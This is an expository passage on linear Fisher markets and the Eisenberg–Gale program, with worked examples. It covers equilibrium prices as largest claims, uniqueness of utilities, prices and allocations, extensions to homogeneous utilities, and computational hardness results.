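Call the fraction $B_iu_{ij}/U_i$ person $i$'s *claim* on good $j$. Suppose that person $k$ holds some of good $j$ but person $i$ has a larger claim on it. Moving $\varepsilon$ of the good from $k$ to $i$ would raise the objective by $\varepsilon$ times the difference between their claims, apart from terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$ this is an improvement, which is impossible because $x$ is already optimal. So only people with the largest claim on a good hold any of it. Let $p_j$ be that largest claim. Then

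$$p_j \;\geq\; \frac{B_i u_{ij}}{U_i} \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \qquad\text{with equality whenever } x_{ij} > 0.$$

These are the *first-order conditions* of the program, also known as the KKT conditions after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. Bogomolnaia and colleagues write them for equal budgets without prices, as the requirement that whoever holds some of a good must have the largest ratio $u_{ij}/U_i$ for it.

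In optimization theory, $p_j$ is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the supply constraint for good $j$, the rate at which the maximum value of the objective rises as the good's supply increases. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) describes equilibrium prices in these terms.

We can now recover the market. Take the goods that person $i$ holds, multiply each equality by $x_{ij}$, and add them up:

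$$\sum_j p_j x_{ij} \;=\; \frac{B_i}{U_i}\sum_j u_{ij}x_{ij} \;=\; B_i.$$

Every bundle costs exactly its owner's budget, although the program contains no budget constraint. Rearranging the first-order conditions also gives

$$\frac{u_{ij}}{p_j} \;\leq\; \frac{U_i}{B_i}, \qquad\text{with equality whenever } x_{ij} > 0.$$

The right-hand side is therefore the most utility that person $i$ can get per unit of money, and $i$ holds only goods that provide it. No bundle that $i$ can afford is better. The goods must also sell out, since giving any remainder to someone who values it would raise the objective. Hence $x$ is a competitive equilibrium at the prices $p_j$.

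Because the program always has a solution, this also proves that an equilibrium exists. Existence proofs for more general markets usually need a fixed-point theorem. In the RAND Corporation paper *Aggregation of Utility Functions*, Eisenberg (1958) points out that when incomes are fixed, separating two convex sets by a plane is enough.

### The goods prices in the example

Return to goods a, b and c, with values 1, 3, 1 for agent 1 and 2, 1, 1 for agent 2, and budgets of 1. At the equal split the utilities are 2.5 and 2. Agent 1's claims on the three goods are then 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4, and agent 2's are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Agent 1 should have more of b, and agent 2 should have more of a and c. If we carry out these transfers completely, both utilities become 3, and the claims are these:

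| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Price (largest claim) | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Agent 1 holds b and agent 2 holds a and c, so each good goes to an agent with the largest claim to it. The prices are the ones at which both agents bought exactly these bundles earlier.

Agent 2 should keep all of c, even though the two agents' claims on it are equal. If agent 1 held a quarter of c, agent 1's utility would be 3.25 and agent 2's would be 2.75. Agent 1's claim on c would then fall to about 0.31 and agent 2's would rise to about 0.36, so that quarter should go back to agent 2.

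We can also check that the prices are multipliers. If the supply of a rises to $1+\varepsilon$ units, it is best to give the extra $\varepsilon$ to agent 2, whose utility rises to $3 + 2\varepsilon$. The objective increases by $\log(1 + 2\varepsilon/3)$, or about $\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon$, so the multiplier for a is 2/3, which is its price.

If agent 1's budget is 2 instead of 1, the solution moves to (4, 2), which we found when agent 1 had twice the bargaining power. The largest claims are now 1, 3/2 and 1/2. Agent 1 buys b and c for 2, and agent 2 buys a for 1.

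The inequality in the first-order conditions is there for a reason, as Patz and Picur (1975), in *Obtaining Consensus Probability Distributions and the Pari-Mutual Method*, discovered when they worked out a race with three horses and three equally rich bettors. Lagrange's original method, which requires an equality for every bettor and every horse, gave them contradictory equations. It assumes that everyone bets on every horse, and with linear utilities people rarely do. Patz and Picur had to divide the problem into nine cases and search the edges of each one. With the answer in hand, the first-order conditions confirm it quickly:

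| | Beliefs | Share of each horse | Utility | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Bettor 2 | 3/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 2/3, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/12, 1/12 |
| Bettor 3 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1/3, 0, 1 | 2/5 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 |

Each budget is 1/3, so bettor 1's claim on horse 2, for instance, is 1/3 times 1/2 divided by 1/2. The largest claims on the three horses are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which are the equilibrium odds. Only bettors with the largest claim on a horse have a share in it. The average beliefs are about 0.62, 0.28 and 0.11, so the favourite again receives a smaller share of the money than the average belief in it.

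### Every equilibrium solves the program

For the other direction, suppose prices $p_j$ and an allocation $x$ form a competitive equilibrium. No price is zero, because somebody wants each good and would demand an unlimited amount of it if it were free. Person $i$ spends the whole budget $B_i$ at the best available rate of utility per unit of money and gets utility $U_i$, so that rate is $U_i/B_i$. Hence $u_{ij}/p_j \leq U_i/B_i$, with equality for the goods that person $i$ buys. These are the first-order conditions again.

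It remains to show that an allocation which meets the first-order conditions is a true maximum. Take any other allocation $x'$ and move from $x$ towards it in a straight line. At the start, the objective changes at the rate

$$\sum_j\sum_i \frac{B_iu_{ij}}{U_i}\,(x'_{ij} - x_{ij}) \;\leq\; \sum_j p_j\sum_i (x'_{ij} - x_{ij}) \;\leq\; 0.$$

The first inequality holds because a person who gains some of good $j$ has a claim of at most $p_j$, while a person who loses some must have held some and so has a claim of exactly $p_j$. The second holds because $x$ already uses the whole supply.

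So the objective does not rise at first, and it cannot rise later either. Utilities change linearly along the path, and the logarithm is *concave*, meaning that its slope decreases as its argument grows. A weighted sum of these logarithms is also concave along the path, so its slope, which is zero or negative at the start, never becomes positive, and no allocation $x'$ gives a higher objective than $x$.

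### A proof without derivatives

There is a shorter way to show that every equilibrium solves the program. Let $B$ be the sum of all the budgets, and compare the equilibrium utilities $U_i$ with the utilities $U'_i$ from any other feasible allocation $x'$. Nobody can get more than $U_i/B_i$ for a unit of money at the equilibrium prices, so

$$U'_i \;\leq\; \frac{U_i}{B_i}\sum_j p_jx'_{ij}.$$

The sum on the right is what $i$'s new bundle would cost, whether or not $i$ could afford it. Multiply by $B_i/U_i$ and add up over all the people:

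$$\sum_i B_i\frac{U'_i}{U_i} \;\leq\; \sum_j p_j\sum_i x'_{ij} \;\leq\; \sum_j p_j \;=\; B.$$

The last step holds because the goods sell out and everyone spends their whole budget. Now apply the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, according to which a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights:

$$\prod_i \left(\frac{U'_i}{U_i}\right)^{B_i/B} \;\leq\; \sum_i\frac{B_i}{B}\cdot\frac{U'_i}{U_i} \;\leq\; 1.$$

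So $\prod_i (U'_i)^{B_i}$ is at most $\prod_i U_i^{B_i}$, and the equilibrium has the largest weighted product.

Eisenberg's 1958 argument is close to this one, but it compares the costs of the bundles rather than the utilities. It uses a lemma about dividing money: if the budgets add up to 1 and we split a unit of money into amounts $a_i$, the product $\prod_i a_i^{B_i}$ is largest when $a_i = B_i$ for everyone. Suppose a planner has all the money, shops for everyone at the equilibrium prices, and wants to maximize the weighted product of utilities. Person $i$ gets utility $U_i/B_i$ from each unit of money the planner spends on their favourite purchases, so the weighted product is a constant times $\prod_i a_i^{B_i}$. The planner therefore maximizes it by giving each person their original budget and letting them shop.

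Eisenberg wanted to know when economists may treat a whole community as a single consumer, rather than how to divide goods fairly. He showed that they can when incomes are fixed and everyone's utility is of a suitable kind, such as linear utility. The community then demands what a single consumer would demand if that consumer's utility for a collection of goods were the largest weighted product of the members' utilities that can be reached by dividing the collection among them. This gives an unambiguous index of the community's standard of living.

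### The same plane as in Nash's proof

With equal budgets of 1, the inequality in the middle of the short proof is

$$\sum_i \frac{U'_i}{U_i} \;\leq\; n.$$

It already appeared, in rescaled utilities, in the proof that only the Nash solution satisfies Nash's axioms. The profiles for which this sum equals $n$ form a plane, or a line for two people. This plane touches the feasible set at the best profile, and the whole feasible set lies on one side of it.

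In the example this line is $U_1 + U_2 = 6$. It contains the edge of the frontier from (3, 3) to (4, 2) and is tangent to the curve $U_1U_2 = 9$ at (3, 3). Every profile with a product above 9 lies beyond the line, where no profile is feasible.

In the Nash proof, we knew that the profile had the largest product and used the convexity of the feasible set to derive the plane. In the market, we know only that people are buying the best they can afford, and we derive the plane from the prices. The arithmetic–geometric inequality then shows that the market profile also has the largest product, which is why the market and the bargaining formula select the same profile.

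The prices also contain information that the plane does not. The right side of the plane's equation is the single number $n$, which the prices split among the goods. In the example, the prices of a, b and c are 2/3, 1 and 1/3, which sum to 2. The feasible set is enough to find the plane and the competitive profile, but finding the prices also requires knowing the goods.

### Why individual shopping maximizes a joint product

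The product of the utilities appears because of how a logarithm responds to growth, although no shopper in this market cares about the product. If someone's utility grows by 1%, its logarithm rises by about 0.01, whether the utility was 3 or 3,000. An extra unit of utility therefore adds to the program's objective in inverse proportion to the utility a person already has. Doubling $U_i$ while the values and the budget stay the same halves the objective's gain from giving person $i$ a little more of any good.

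Gao and Kroer's proof uses this to explain why each person spends their whole budget. If person $i$'s whole bundle grows by 1%, $B_i\log U_i$ rises by about 1% of $B_i$, whatever the bundle contains. Prices measure the value of goods to the objective, so at an optimum the extra goods must cost the same amount. If they cost less, enlarging the bundle would raise the objective, and if they cost more, shrinking it would. So 1% of the bundle costs 1% of $B_i$, and the whole bundle costs $B_i$.

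With another function in place of the logarithm, this generally fails. Suppose that we maximize $\sum_i f(U_i)$ for some increasing, concave and differentiable function $f$. Person $i$'s claim on good $j$ becomes $f'(U_i)u_{ij}$, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. If the largest claims are the prices, person $i$'s bundle costs

$$\sum_j f'(U_i)\,u_{ij}x_{ij} \;=\; f'(U_i)\,U_i.$$

This equals a fixed budget $B_i$ at every level of utility only if $f'(U_i)$ is $B_i/U_i$, which means $f(U_i)$ is $B_i\log U_i$ plus a constant. For the plain sum of utilities, $f'(U_i)$ is 1, so each bundle costs as much as the utility it provides. If agent 2 doubles all their numbers, to 4, 2 and 2, the plain sum is largest when agent 1 has b and agent 2 has a and c. At the corresponding prices of 4, 3 and 2, agent 1 spends 3 and agent 2 spends 6, so agent 2 gets twice agent 1's budget just by writing down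 larger numbers.

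## What is unique: utilities, prices or allocations

The competitive equilibria are exactly the solutions of the Eisenberg–Gale program, and there can be more than one. When utilities are linear, each person's utility and every price are the same in all equilibria, but the allocation, meaning who holds which goods, can differ.

Eisenberg proved that, for given supplies and budgets, each buyer's utility is the same in every equilibrium. This is Theorem 4 of his 1958 RAND paper, which *Management Science* published in 1961. He added that prices need not be unique without further assumptions, and that "certainly one cannot expect equilibrium distributions to be unique".

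### Why everyone's utility is unique

With equal budgets, utilities are unique for the same reason that the Nash solution is. If two different utility profiles both had the largest product, their midpoint would have a larger one. For example, (2, 4.5) and (4.5, 2) both have a product of 9, but their midpoint (3.25, 3.25) has a product of about 10.6. The same argument works with unequal budgets because the logarithm is strictly concave, so averaging two solutions with different utilities would raise the budget-weighted sum of logarithms.

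The proof without derivatives leads to the same conclusion. Suppose one equilibrium gives utilities $U_i$ and a second gives $U'_i$. In that proof, the weighted geometric mean of the ratios $U'_i/U_i$ was at most their arithmetic mean, which was at most 1. Both equilibria have the same weighted product of utilities, so the geometric mean is 1, and therefore the arithmetic mean is too. The two means are equal only when all the ratios are the same, so each ratio is 1. Eisenberg's own proof also relies on this case of equality.

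Any equilibrium prices also support any equilibrium allocation. At the first equilibrium's prices, person $i$ cannot get a utility of $U_i$ for less than $B_i$, so their bundle in the second equilibrium must cost at least $B_i$. Together these bundles cost no more than the sum of the budgets, so each costs exactly $B_i$. The second allocation is therefore also an equilibrium at the first equilibrium's prices.

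All this assumes that every person wants something. Suppose there is one good, which person 1 wants and person 2 doesn't. Each has a budget of 1, and person 2 doesn't care how much of it they spend. If person 2 spends it all on the good, the price is 2 and each person gets half. If person 2 buys nothing, the price is 1 and person 1 gets the whole good. Both outcomes are competitive divisions, but person 1's utility is twice as high in the second. Bogomolnaia and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out people who value none of the goods. They also leave out goods that nobody wants, though these are harmless. Such a good must have a price of zero, since nobody would spend money on it, and who takes it doesn't affect anyone's utility.

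### Prices

By the first-order conditions, the price of a good is the largest claim on it:

$$p_j = \max_i \frac{B_iu_{ij}}{U_i}.$$

The values and budgets are given and the utilities are unique, so the prices must be unique too. They are 2/3 for good a, 1 for good b and 1/3 for good c.

*Statistical Inference for Fisher Market Equilibrium* (2022) interprets this formula as an auction in which the highest bidder for each good wins it and pays their bid. Each buyer multiplies all their values by the same number, $B_i/U_i$, to get their bids.

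With other utilities, prices may not be unique, as Eisenberg warned. Suppose a buyer with a budget of 1 wants left and right shoes only in equal amounts, so that $U = \min(x_{\text{left}}, x_{\text{right}})$, and there is one unit of each. The buyer takes both goods whenever the two prices add up to 1, whether they are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. The same is true with two buyers of this kind. In an example from *Yquilibrium* (2023), they have incomes $m$ and $1-m$ and receive those fractions of both goods at any pair of prices that sum to 1.

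The formula fails here because it requires the good to have a single marginal value to its holder. With linear utility, gaining $\varepsilon$ of a good raises utility by exactly as much as losing $\varepsilon$ lowers it. But for someone whose shoes are all in matching pairs, an extra left shoe adds nothing, while losing one lowers utility by the value of a whole pair. The price can lie anywhere between these two values. We can use any of these prices, because the money is artificial and everyone's utility is the same at all of them.

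Fixed budgets also help make prices unique. In an *exchange economy*, people own the goods, and their income is whatever their goods sell for. Suppose two people own one good each, and each values their own good at 2 and the other person's at 1. Both keep what they have as long as neither price is more than twice the other, so many price ratios are possible. If they instead owned nothing and each had a budget of 1, they would end up with the same goods, but each would have to spend exactly 1, so both prices would be 1. Brânzei, Devanur and Rabani (2019) note in *Proportional Dynamics in Exchange Economies* that utilities are unique in linear exchange economies, but prices need not be.

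They also study a process in which people bid for goods every day with the money from the previous day's sales. In one example, two people each want only the other's good and start with 1/3 and 2/3 of the money. On the first day, each gets all of the good they want, which is the equilibrium allocation. But they swap all their money every day, so the price of each good alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 and never settles at the equilibrium value of 1/2.

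### Allocations

Suppose two people each have a budget of 1 and value good a at 2 and good b at 1. The equilibrium prices are 4/3 and 2/3, and both people get a utility of 1.5. In one equilibrium, each person gets half of each good. One of them could then trade their half of b for a quarter of a without changing either person's utility. That person would have three quarters of a, and the other would have the remaining quarter and all of b. This allocation is also an equilibrium, and so is any allocation partway through the trade.

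In a linear Fisher market, an allocation is an equilibrium exactly when it gives everyone their equilibrium utility, because it then maximizes the weighted product of utilities. These requirements are linear equations in the amounts $x_{ij}$, so the equilibrium allocations form a convex polytope, as *Matching Markets* states. There is therefore either one equilibrium allocation or infinitely many. All of them are equilibria at the same prices, so they are all envy-free when budgets are equal.

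A tie for one good is not enough to make the allocation non-unique. In the running example, b and c give agent 1 the same utility per unit of money, yet there is only one equilibrium allocation. To buy some of c, agent 1 would have to give up some of b. The only other possible buyer of b is agent 2, who would not buy it because a and c both give agent 2 more utility per unit of money.

There can be more than one equilibrium allocation only if some people and goods form a closed loop, in which each person is equally willing to spend money on the good before them and the good after them. With two people, this means two goods with the same ratio $u_{1j}/u_{2j}$, as when both people have identical tastes. With three or more people, a loop can exist even if everybody's tastes are different. Suppose that person 1 values only a and b, person 2 only b and c, and person 3 only c and a, all at 1. With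 budgets of 1, every price is 1 and everyone gets a utility of 1. The three people can take a, b and c respectively, or b, c and a, or any mixture of the two allocations. If person 1's value for a rises to 1.1, only the first of these allocations is still an equilibrium.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues use such loops to describe efficient allocations in general. Suppose that persons 1 and 2 share b, persons 2 and 3 share c, and persons 3 and 1 share a, and consider the product

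$$\frac{u_{1b}}{u_{2b}}\cdot\frac{u_{2c}}{u_{3c}}\cdot\frac{u_{3a}}{u_{1a}}.$$

If the product is above 1, all three people gain when person 1 gives a little of a to person 3, person 3 gives some of c to person 2, and person 2 gives some of b to person 1, in suitable amounts. If it is below 1, they all gain from the reverse trade. Neither case is possible at an efficient allocation, so the product must be 1. The three can then trade around the loop without changing anybody's utility until one of them runs out of a good, which breaks the loop.

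By repeating this, we can reach any efficient utility profile with an allocation that has no loops. If we draw a line from each person to every good they hold, this drawing has at most $n + m - 1$ lines for $n$ people and $m$ goods. Every good has at least one line and a shared good has at least two, so at most $n-1$ goods are shared. For example, ten people dividing a hundred heirlooms need to share at most nine of them.

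The same paper proves that for almost all tables of values, each efficient profile comes from only one allocation. Suppose two different allocations gave the same profile. Someone would have more of some good in the first allocation than in the second, so someone else would have less of it. To get the same utility in both, the second person would need more of another good in the first allocation, so a third person would have less of that good, and so on. There are finitely many people, so this chain must return to someone already in it. The average of the two allocations would then contain a loop, and the product for that loop would have to be exactly 1. Changing any one of the values in the loop, even slightly, would make the product differ from 1.

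Exceptions to "almost all" are more likely when people spread whole points over a list of items. If two siblings each give a clock as many points as a vase, their ratios for the two items are equal. But everyone is indifferent between the equilibrium allocations, so they can choose one that is easy to carry out. The two people with identical tastes, for instance, can share only good a instead of cutting both goods in half.

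### Markets where utilities are not unique

With other kinds of utility, people can care a great deal about which equilibrium they get, even when their incomes are equal. Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, describe two people who start with equal amounts of two goods, which we can call bread and wine. Person 1 has utility $0.1\,v(\text{bread}) + 0.9\,v(\text{wine})$, and person 2 has the same utility with the weights exchanged. If $v$ is the logarithm, there is one equilibrium. If $v$ is quadratic, there are three. With one unit of each good and $v(x) = x - x^2/2$, they are:

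| Price of wine divided by price of bread | Utility of person 1 | Utility of person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.479 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 3.25 | 0.396 | 0.479 |

Everyone does better than the 0.375 they would get from consuming their own half of each good, but they disagree about which equilibrium is best. When wine becomes more expensive, person 2's bread sells for less, but their wine is worth more. At equal prices, person 2 already has 0.9 of the bread and gains little from more. So when wine is expensive, person 2 spends much of their income on it and consumes 0.35 of the wine, compared with 0.1 at equal prices. Near equal prices, raising the price of wine therefore increases total demand for it, which allows supply and demand to match at more than one price.

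The gap can be much larger. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024), in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*, give an example with $n$ people, $n$ goods and equal budgets of 1. Each of the first $n-1$ people values a different one of the first $n-1$ goods, but gains nothing from more than one unit of it. They also get a tiny benefit from the last good. The last person wants only the last good. In one equilibrium, every price is 1 and the last person gets all of the last good. In another, the first $n-1$ goods are free, so the people who value them get them for nothing and spend their whole budgets on the last good. This raises its price to $n$, and the last person can buy only $1/n$ of it. With ten people, the last person's utility is 1 in the first equilibrium and 0.1 in the second.

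Economists who study markets may accept a few equilibria. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) presents a finite number of equilibria as a sound basis for economic decisions. A division rule needs more than a finite number, because people use it to settle a disagreement. If it allows all three outcomes in the table, persons 1 and 2 still have to bargain over them, and each has a reason to hold out for a different row. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prefer rules with a single utility profile because such rules avoid this further bargaining. The competitive rule has this advantage for goods with linear utilities, but not for chores.

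## Which utilities the theorem covers

The market and the Nash product give the same result for many utilities that are not linear. Eisenberg proved the theorem for every utility function that is continuous, concave and *homogeneous of degree one*. Concavity means that the utility of the average of two bundles is at least the average of their utilities. Homogeneity of degree one means that multiplying a bundle by $t$ multiplies its utility by $t$. The utility function of the person who wants left and right shoes only in equal amounts meets both conditions, although a single left shoe is worthless to them.

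### Where the proof uses homogeneity

For linear utilities, we found what each person spends by multiplying their claims by the amounts they hold and adding up. For other differentiable utilities, the marginal utility $\partial U_i/\partial x_{ij}$ takes the place of the fixed value $u_{ij}$, and person $i$'s bundle costs

$$\sum_j p_jx_{ij} \;=\; \frac{B_i}{U_i}\sum_j \frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_{ij}}\,x_{ij}.$$

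The sum on the right is the rate at which utility rises when the whole bundle grows in proportion. If utility is homogeneous of degree one, making the bundle 1% larger raises utility by 1%, so the sum is $U_i$ and the bundle costs exactly $B_i$. Jain, Vazirani and Ye, in *Market equilibria for homothetic, quasi-concave utilities and economies of scale in production*, give the general rule that if multiplying the bundle by $t$ multiplies utility by $t^d$, the sum is $d\,U_i$. The bundle then costs $d$ times the budget.

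Eisenberg avoided derivatives by comparing the best bundle with slightly larger and slightly smaller copies of itself. The larger copies show that the bundle costs at least the budget, and the smaller copies show that it costs at most the budget.

The shorter proof, which compares utilities at equilibrium prices, uses homogeneity in a different place, to show that a bundle costing $t$ times person $i$'s budget gives them a utility of at most $tU_i$. If it gave them more, dividing the bundle by $t$ would produce an affordable bundle with a utility above $U_i$. The rest of the proof needs no changes.

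Three families of utilities that economists often use meet Eisenberg's conditions:

- *Cobb–Douglas* utility is $\prod_j x_j^{a_j}$, with exponents that add up to 1, and the buyer spends the fraction $a_j$ of the budget on good $j$ at any prices.
- *Fixed-proportion* or Leontief utility is $\min_j x_j/v_j$, and the buyer wants the goods only in the proportions $v_j$.
- *Constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) utility is $\bigl(\sum_j (a_jx_j)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\bigr)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$, where a larger $\sigma$ means that the buyer more readily replaces goods that become expensive.

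Fixed proportions, Cobb–Douglas and linear utility are the limits of CES preferences as $\sigma$ approaches 0, 1 and infinity, respectively. The Cobb–Douglas case explains why Toda and Walsh's example with bread and wine has one equilibrium when $v$ is the logarithm. Each person's utility is then the logarithm of a Cobb–Douglas utility, so it ranks all bundles in the same order.

### Square roots and attitudes to risk

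Replacing $U_i$ with $\sqrt{U_i}$ can change which division has the largest Nash product. Suppose that two people with budgets of 1 share one unit of a single good. Person 1's utility from an amount $x$ is $x$, and person 2's is $\sqrt{x}$. Both want as much of the good as possible, so its price is 2 and each of them buys half. But if person 1 gets $x$ and person 2 gets the rest, the Nash product is $x\sqrt{1-x}$, which is largest at $x = 2/3$.

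Person 2's utility is homogeneous of degree 1/2. At the division that maximizes the product of utilities, the first-order conditions give a price of 3/2, so person 1 spends 1 and person 2 spends only 1/2. In general, $\log U^d = d\log U$, so giving someone a utility of degree $d$ has the same effect on the product as multiplying their budget by $d$. Squaring person 2's utility makes it homogeneous of degree one, and the product becomes $x(1-x)$, which is largest at the equal split.

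Jain and colleagues extend this correction to *homothetic* preferences, which rank two bundles the same way when both are multiplied by the same positive number. They define the new utility of a bundle as the number by which we must divide it to get a bundle whose original utility is 1. For example, $\log(1+x)$ is not homogeneous of any degree, but it equals 1 at $x = e-1$, so the new utility is $x/(e-1)$. The new utility meets Eisenberg's conditions when the preferences are also continuous and increasing, and an average of two bundles is never worse than both.

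This correction leaves everyone's purchases unchanged, but it can change the attitudes to risk that their utilities represent. If $\sqrt{x}$ measures how person 2 chooses between gambles, they value an even chance of the whole good as much as a quarter of it for certain. Under the corrected utility, they would value that chance as much as half of the good for certain. Nash's solution uses the original utility and gives person 2, who is cautious, a third of the good.

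The same happens with goods a, b and c. Suppose agent 1 is risk-neutral and $\sqrt{U_2}$ describes agent 2's choices between gambles. The product $U_1\sqrt{U_2}$ is largest where $U_1^2U_2$ is, at (4, 2), so agent 2 loses all of c. With equal budgets, the market still leads to (3, 3), because agent 2 ranks the bundles as before.

The market and the Nash solution agree if everyone's utility has the same degree, because raising every utility to the same power doesn't change which allocation has the largest product of utilities. They can therefore agree for people who dislike risk, as long as they all dislike it equally in this sense. When the degrees differ, the Nash solution is the market outcome with budgets proportional to the degrees. This may predict negotiations well when one side fears a breakdown more than the other. But a sibling's greater fear of a breakdown is a poor reason to give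 them fewer heirlooms, so the degree-one version seems better for fair division.

### A community that shops like one person

Homogeneity also allowed Eisenberg to treat a community with fixed incomes as a single consumer, who demands what the members demand together. If $\beta_i$ is person $i$'s fraction of all the money, this aggregate consumer's utility for a collection of goods $x$ is

$$U(x) = \max \prod_i \left(\frac{U_i(x_i)}{\beta_i}\right)^{\beta_i},$$

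where the maximum is over all ways of dividing $x$ among the members.

For example, suppose one person wants only bread, another wants only wine, and they have equal budgets. Each spends everything on the good they want, so at any prices the two together spend half their money on bread and half on wine. A Cobb–Douglas consumer with utility $\sqrt{\text{bread}\times\text{wine}}$ does the same. The formula gives twice this function, which represents the same preferences.

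Calculating $U(x)$ usually means solving an Eisenberg–Gale program for every collection of goods. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, found an easier description that starts from prices. Let the *expenditure function* $E_i(p)$ be the smallest amount of money that buys person $i$ one unit of utility at prices $p$. If the price of good $j$ rises by a small $\varepsilon$, the person's bundle costs $\varepsilon x_{ij}$ more, which is a fraction $\varepsilon x_{ij}/B_i$ of the budget. Because of homogeneity, the cost of a unit of utility rises by the same fraction. The demand $x_{ij}$ is therefore $B_i$ times the rate at which $\log E_i$ rises with the price of good $j$. Adding up everyone's demands gives

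$$\log E(p) = \sum_i \beta_i\log E_i(p)$$

for the aggregate consumer. To combine preferences, we only need to average the logarithms of the expenditure functions, with incomes as weights. In the example, a unit of utility costs $p_{\text{bread}}$ for one person and $p_{\text{wine}}$ for the other, so it costs the aggregate consumer $\sqrt{p_{\text{bread}}\,p_{\text{wine}}}$.

This aggregate consumer changes when incomes change. Economists have often wanted a representative consumer who does not depend on how income is distributed, but with homothetic preferences this is possible only if everyone has identical preferences. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev cite a converse by Jerison (1984), which shows that without homotheticity an aggregate consumer can fail to exist when incomes are fixed.

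The aggregate consumer can be used to predict purchases but is an unreliable measure of welfare. In an example from the same paper, a community with an income of 3 always spends 1 on the first good and 2 on the second. A tariff changes the prices from 1 and 64 to 32 and 32. If all the members have the same Cobb–Douglas preferences, a unit of utility becomes twice as expensive, which is as bad for them as losing half their income at the old prices. If instead the community consists of one person with an income of 1 who wants only the first good and another with an income of 2 who wants only the second, the tariff is equivalent to the first losing 31/32 in income at the old prices and the second gaining 2. Total demand is the same in both communities, so it cannot be used to tell whether the tariff hurts everyone or hurts one person and helps the other.

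### When more of the same is worth less

Many people would get less from a second loaf of bread than from the first, and their taste for bread may depend on how much wine they already have. Their utilities can be concave without being homothetic, in which case no rescaling makes them homogeneous. Maximizing the Nash product is still a convex problem, because the logarithm of a concave utility is concave, and the best utility profile is still unique. But the solution need not be a market equilibrium.

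Suppose there is one unit each of bread and wine. Person 1 wants only bread, so $U_1 = \text{bread}$. Person 2 can use only half a unit of wine and has a slight taste for bread:

$$U_2 = \min(2\times\text{wine},\,1) + 0.2\times\text{bread}.$$

There is more wine than anyone can use, so its equilibrium price is zero. Person 2 takes the wine for free, and both people spend their whole budgets on bread. With equal budgets, each gets half the bread, and the utilities are 0.5 and 1.1. The Nash product is 0.55, but it would be 1 if person 1 got all the bread.

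The first-order conditions for maximizing the product of utilities give prices of 1 for bread and 0 for wine. At these prices, person 2 spends nothing, although they would like some bread and have money for it. When utility is concave, making a bundle 1% larger raises utility by at most 1%, so nobody spends more than their budget, but some people may spend less.

Garg and colleagues bound the mismatch by proving that, at the prices from the first-order conditions, everyone gets at least half the utility of the best bundle they could afford. This is because an extra unit of money buys person $i$ at most $U_i/B_i$ more utility, so spending a second budget on top of the current bundle would at most double $U_i$. So when budgets are equal, nobody values another person's bundle at more than twice their own.

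A second result is that in any market equilibrium, the weighted geometric mean of the utilities is at least $(1/e)^{1/e}$, or about 0.69, of its largest possible value. The proof uses the cost, at equilibrium prices, of the bundles that maximize this mean. If someone's bundle costs three times their budget, they could have bought a third of it, which by concavity gives at least a third of its utility. People whose bundles cost no more than their budgets do at least as well in equilibrium as they would with those bundles. Together the bundles cost no more than the total money, so not everyone's bundle can cost more than their budget. In the worst case, the people whose bundles do cost more have $1/e$ of the money and get $1/e$ of the utility those bundles would give them.

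Garg and colleagues give an example that comes close to this worst case. Person 1 has a budget of 1 and wants the first good. Person 2 has a budget of $e-1$, or about 1.72, and wants almost all of the second good, then has only a slight interest in the first. The second good costs very little, so person 2 spends nearly all their money on the first. Person 1 ends up with about 37% of the first good, while maximizing the Nash product would give them almost all of it.

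The same authors also show that if everyone's utility is a sum of concave functions, one for each good, then maximizing the product gives each person at least half of what they would get in the market equilibrium that is best for them. Equilibria have no similar guarantee relative to the maximized product. Person 1's loss suggests this, and in a larger example someone's utility in the only equilibrium is a tenth of what it is when the product is maximized. The guarantee of half also fails for some utilities that are not sums of this kind. In one example with over ten thousand people, a person's utility is 101 in an equilibrium and less than 12 when the product is maximized.

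### Equilibrium becomes hard to compute

Person 2's utility for bread and wine is *separable piecewise-linear concave*. It is a sum of functions, one for each good, and each function's graph is made of straight pieces that get less steep as the amount of the good increases. For such utilities, finding a market equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD and probably has no fast algorithm. PPAD is a class of search problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a game.

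*Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles and the Need for a PCP* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) gives the first hardness results for equal budgets. They hold even for capped linear utilities, where the utility from each good grows in proportion to its amount up to a limit. The problem stays hard even if buyers accept bundles slightly worse than the best affordable ones and supply and demand can differ by any fixed amount below 1/9 of a unit.

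For a fixed loss of utility, however small, this result assumed the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. The conjecture is that, in a network of simple arithmetic operations, finding values that approximately satisfy all but a small fixed fraction of the operations is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Deligkas and colleagues also proved a converse, that the conjecture is true if finding these approximate equilibria is hard for a broad class of markets. In *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI has announced a proof of a stronger form of the conjecture, but they still treat the conjecture as an assumption.

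Maximizing the product, by contrast, can be done quickly and gives everyone at least half the highest utility they can afford. A fast algorithm might be able to guarantee more than half, but if the conjecture is true, fast algorithms cannot guarantee fractions arbitrarily close to 1 unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly.

### Incomes that depend on prices

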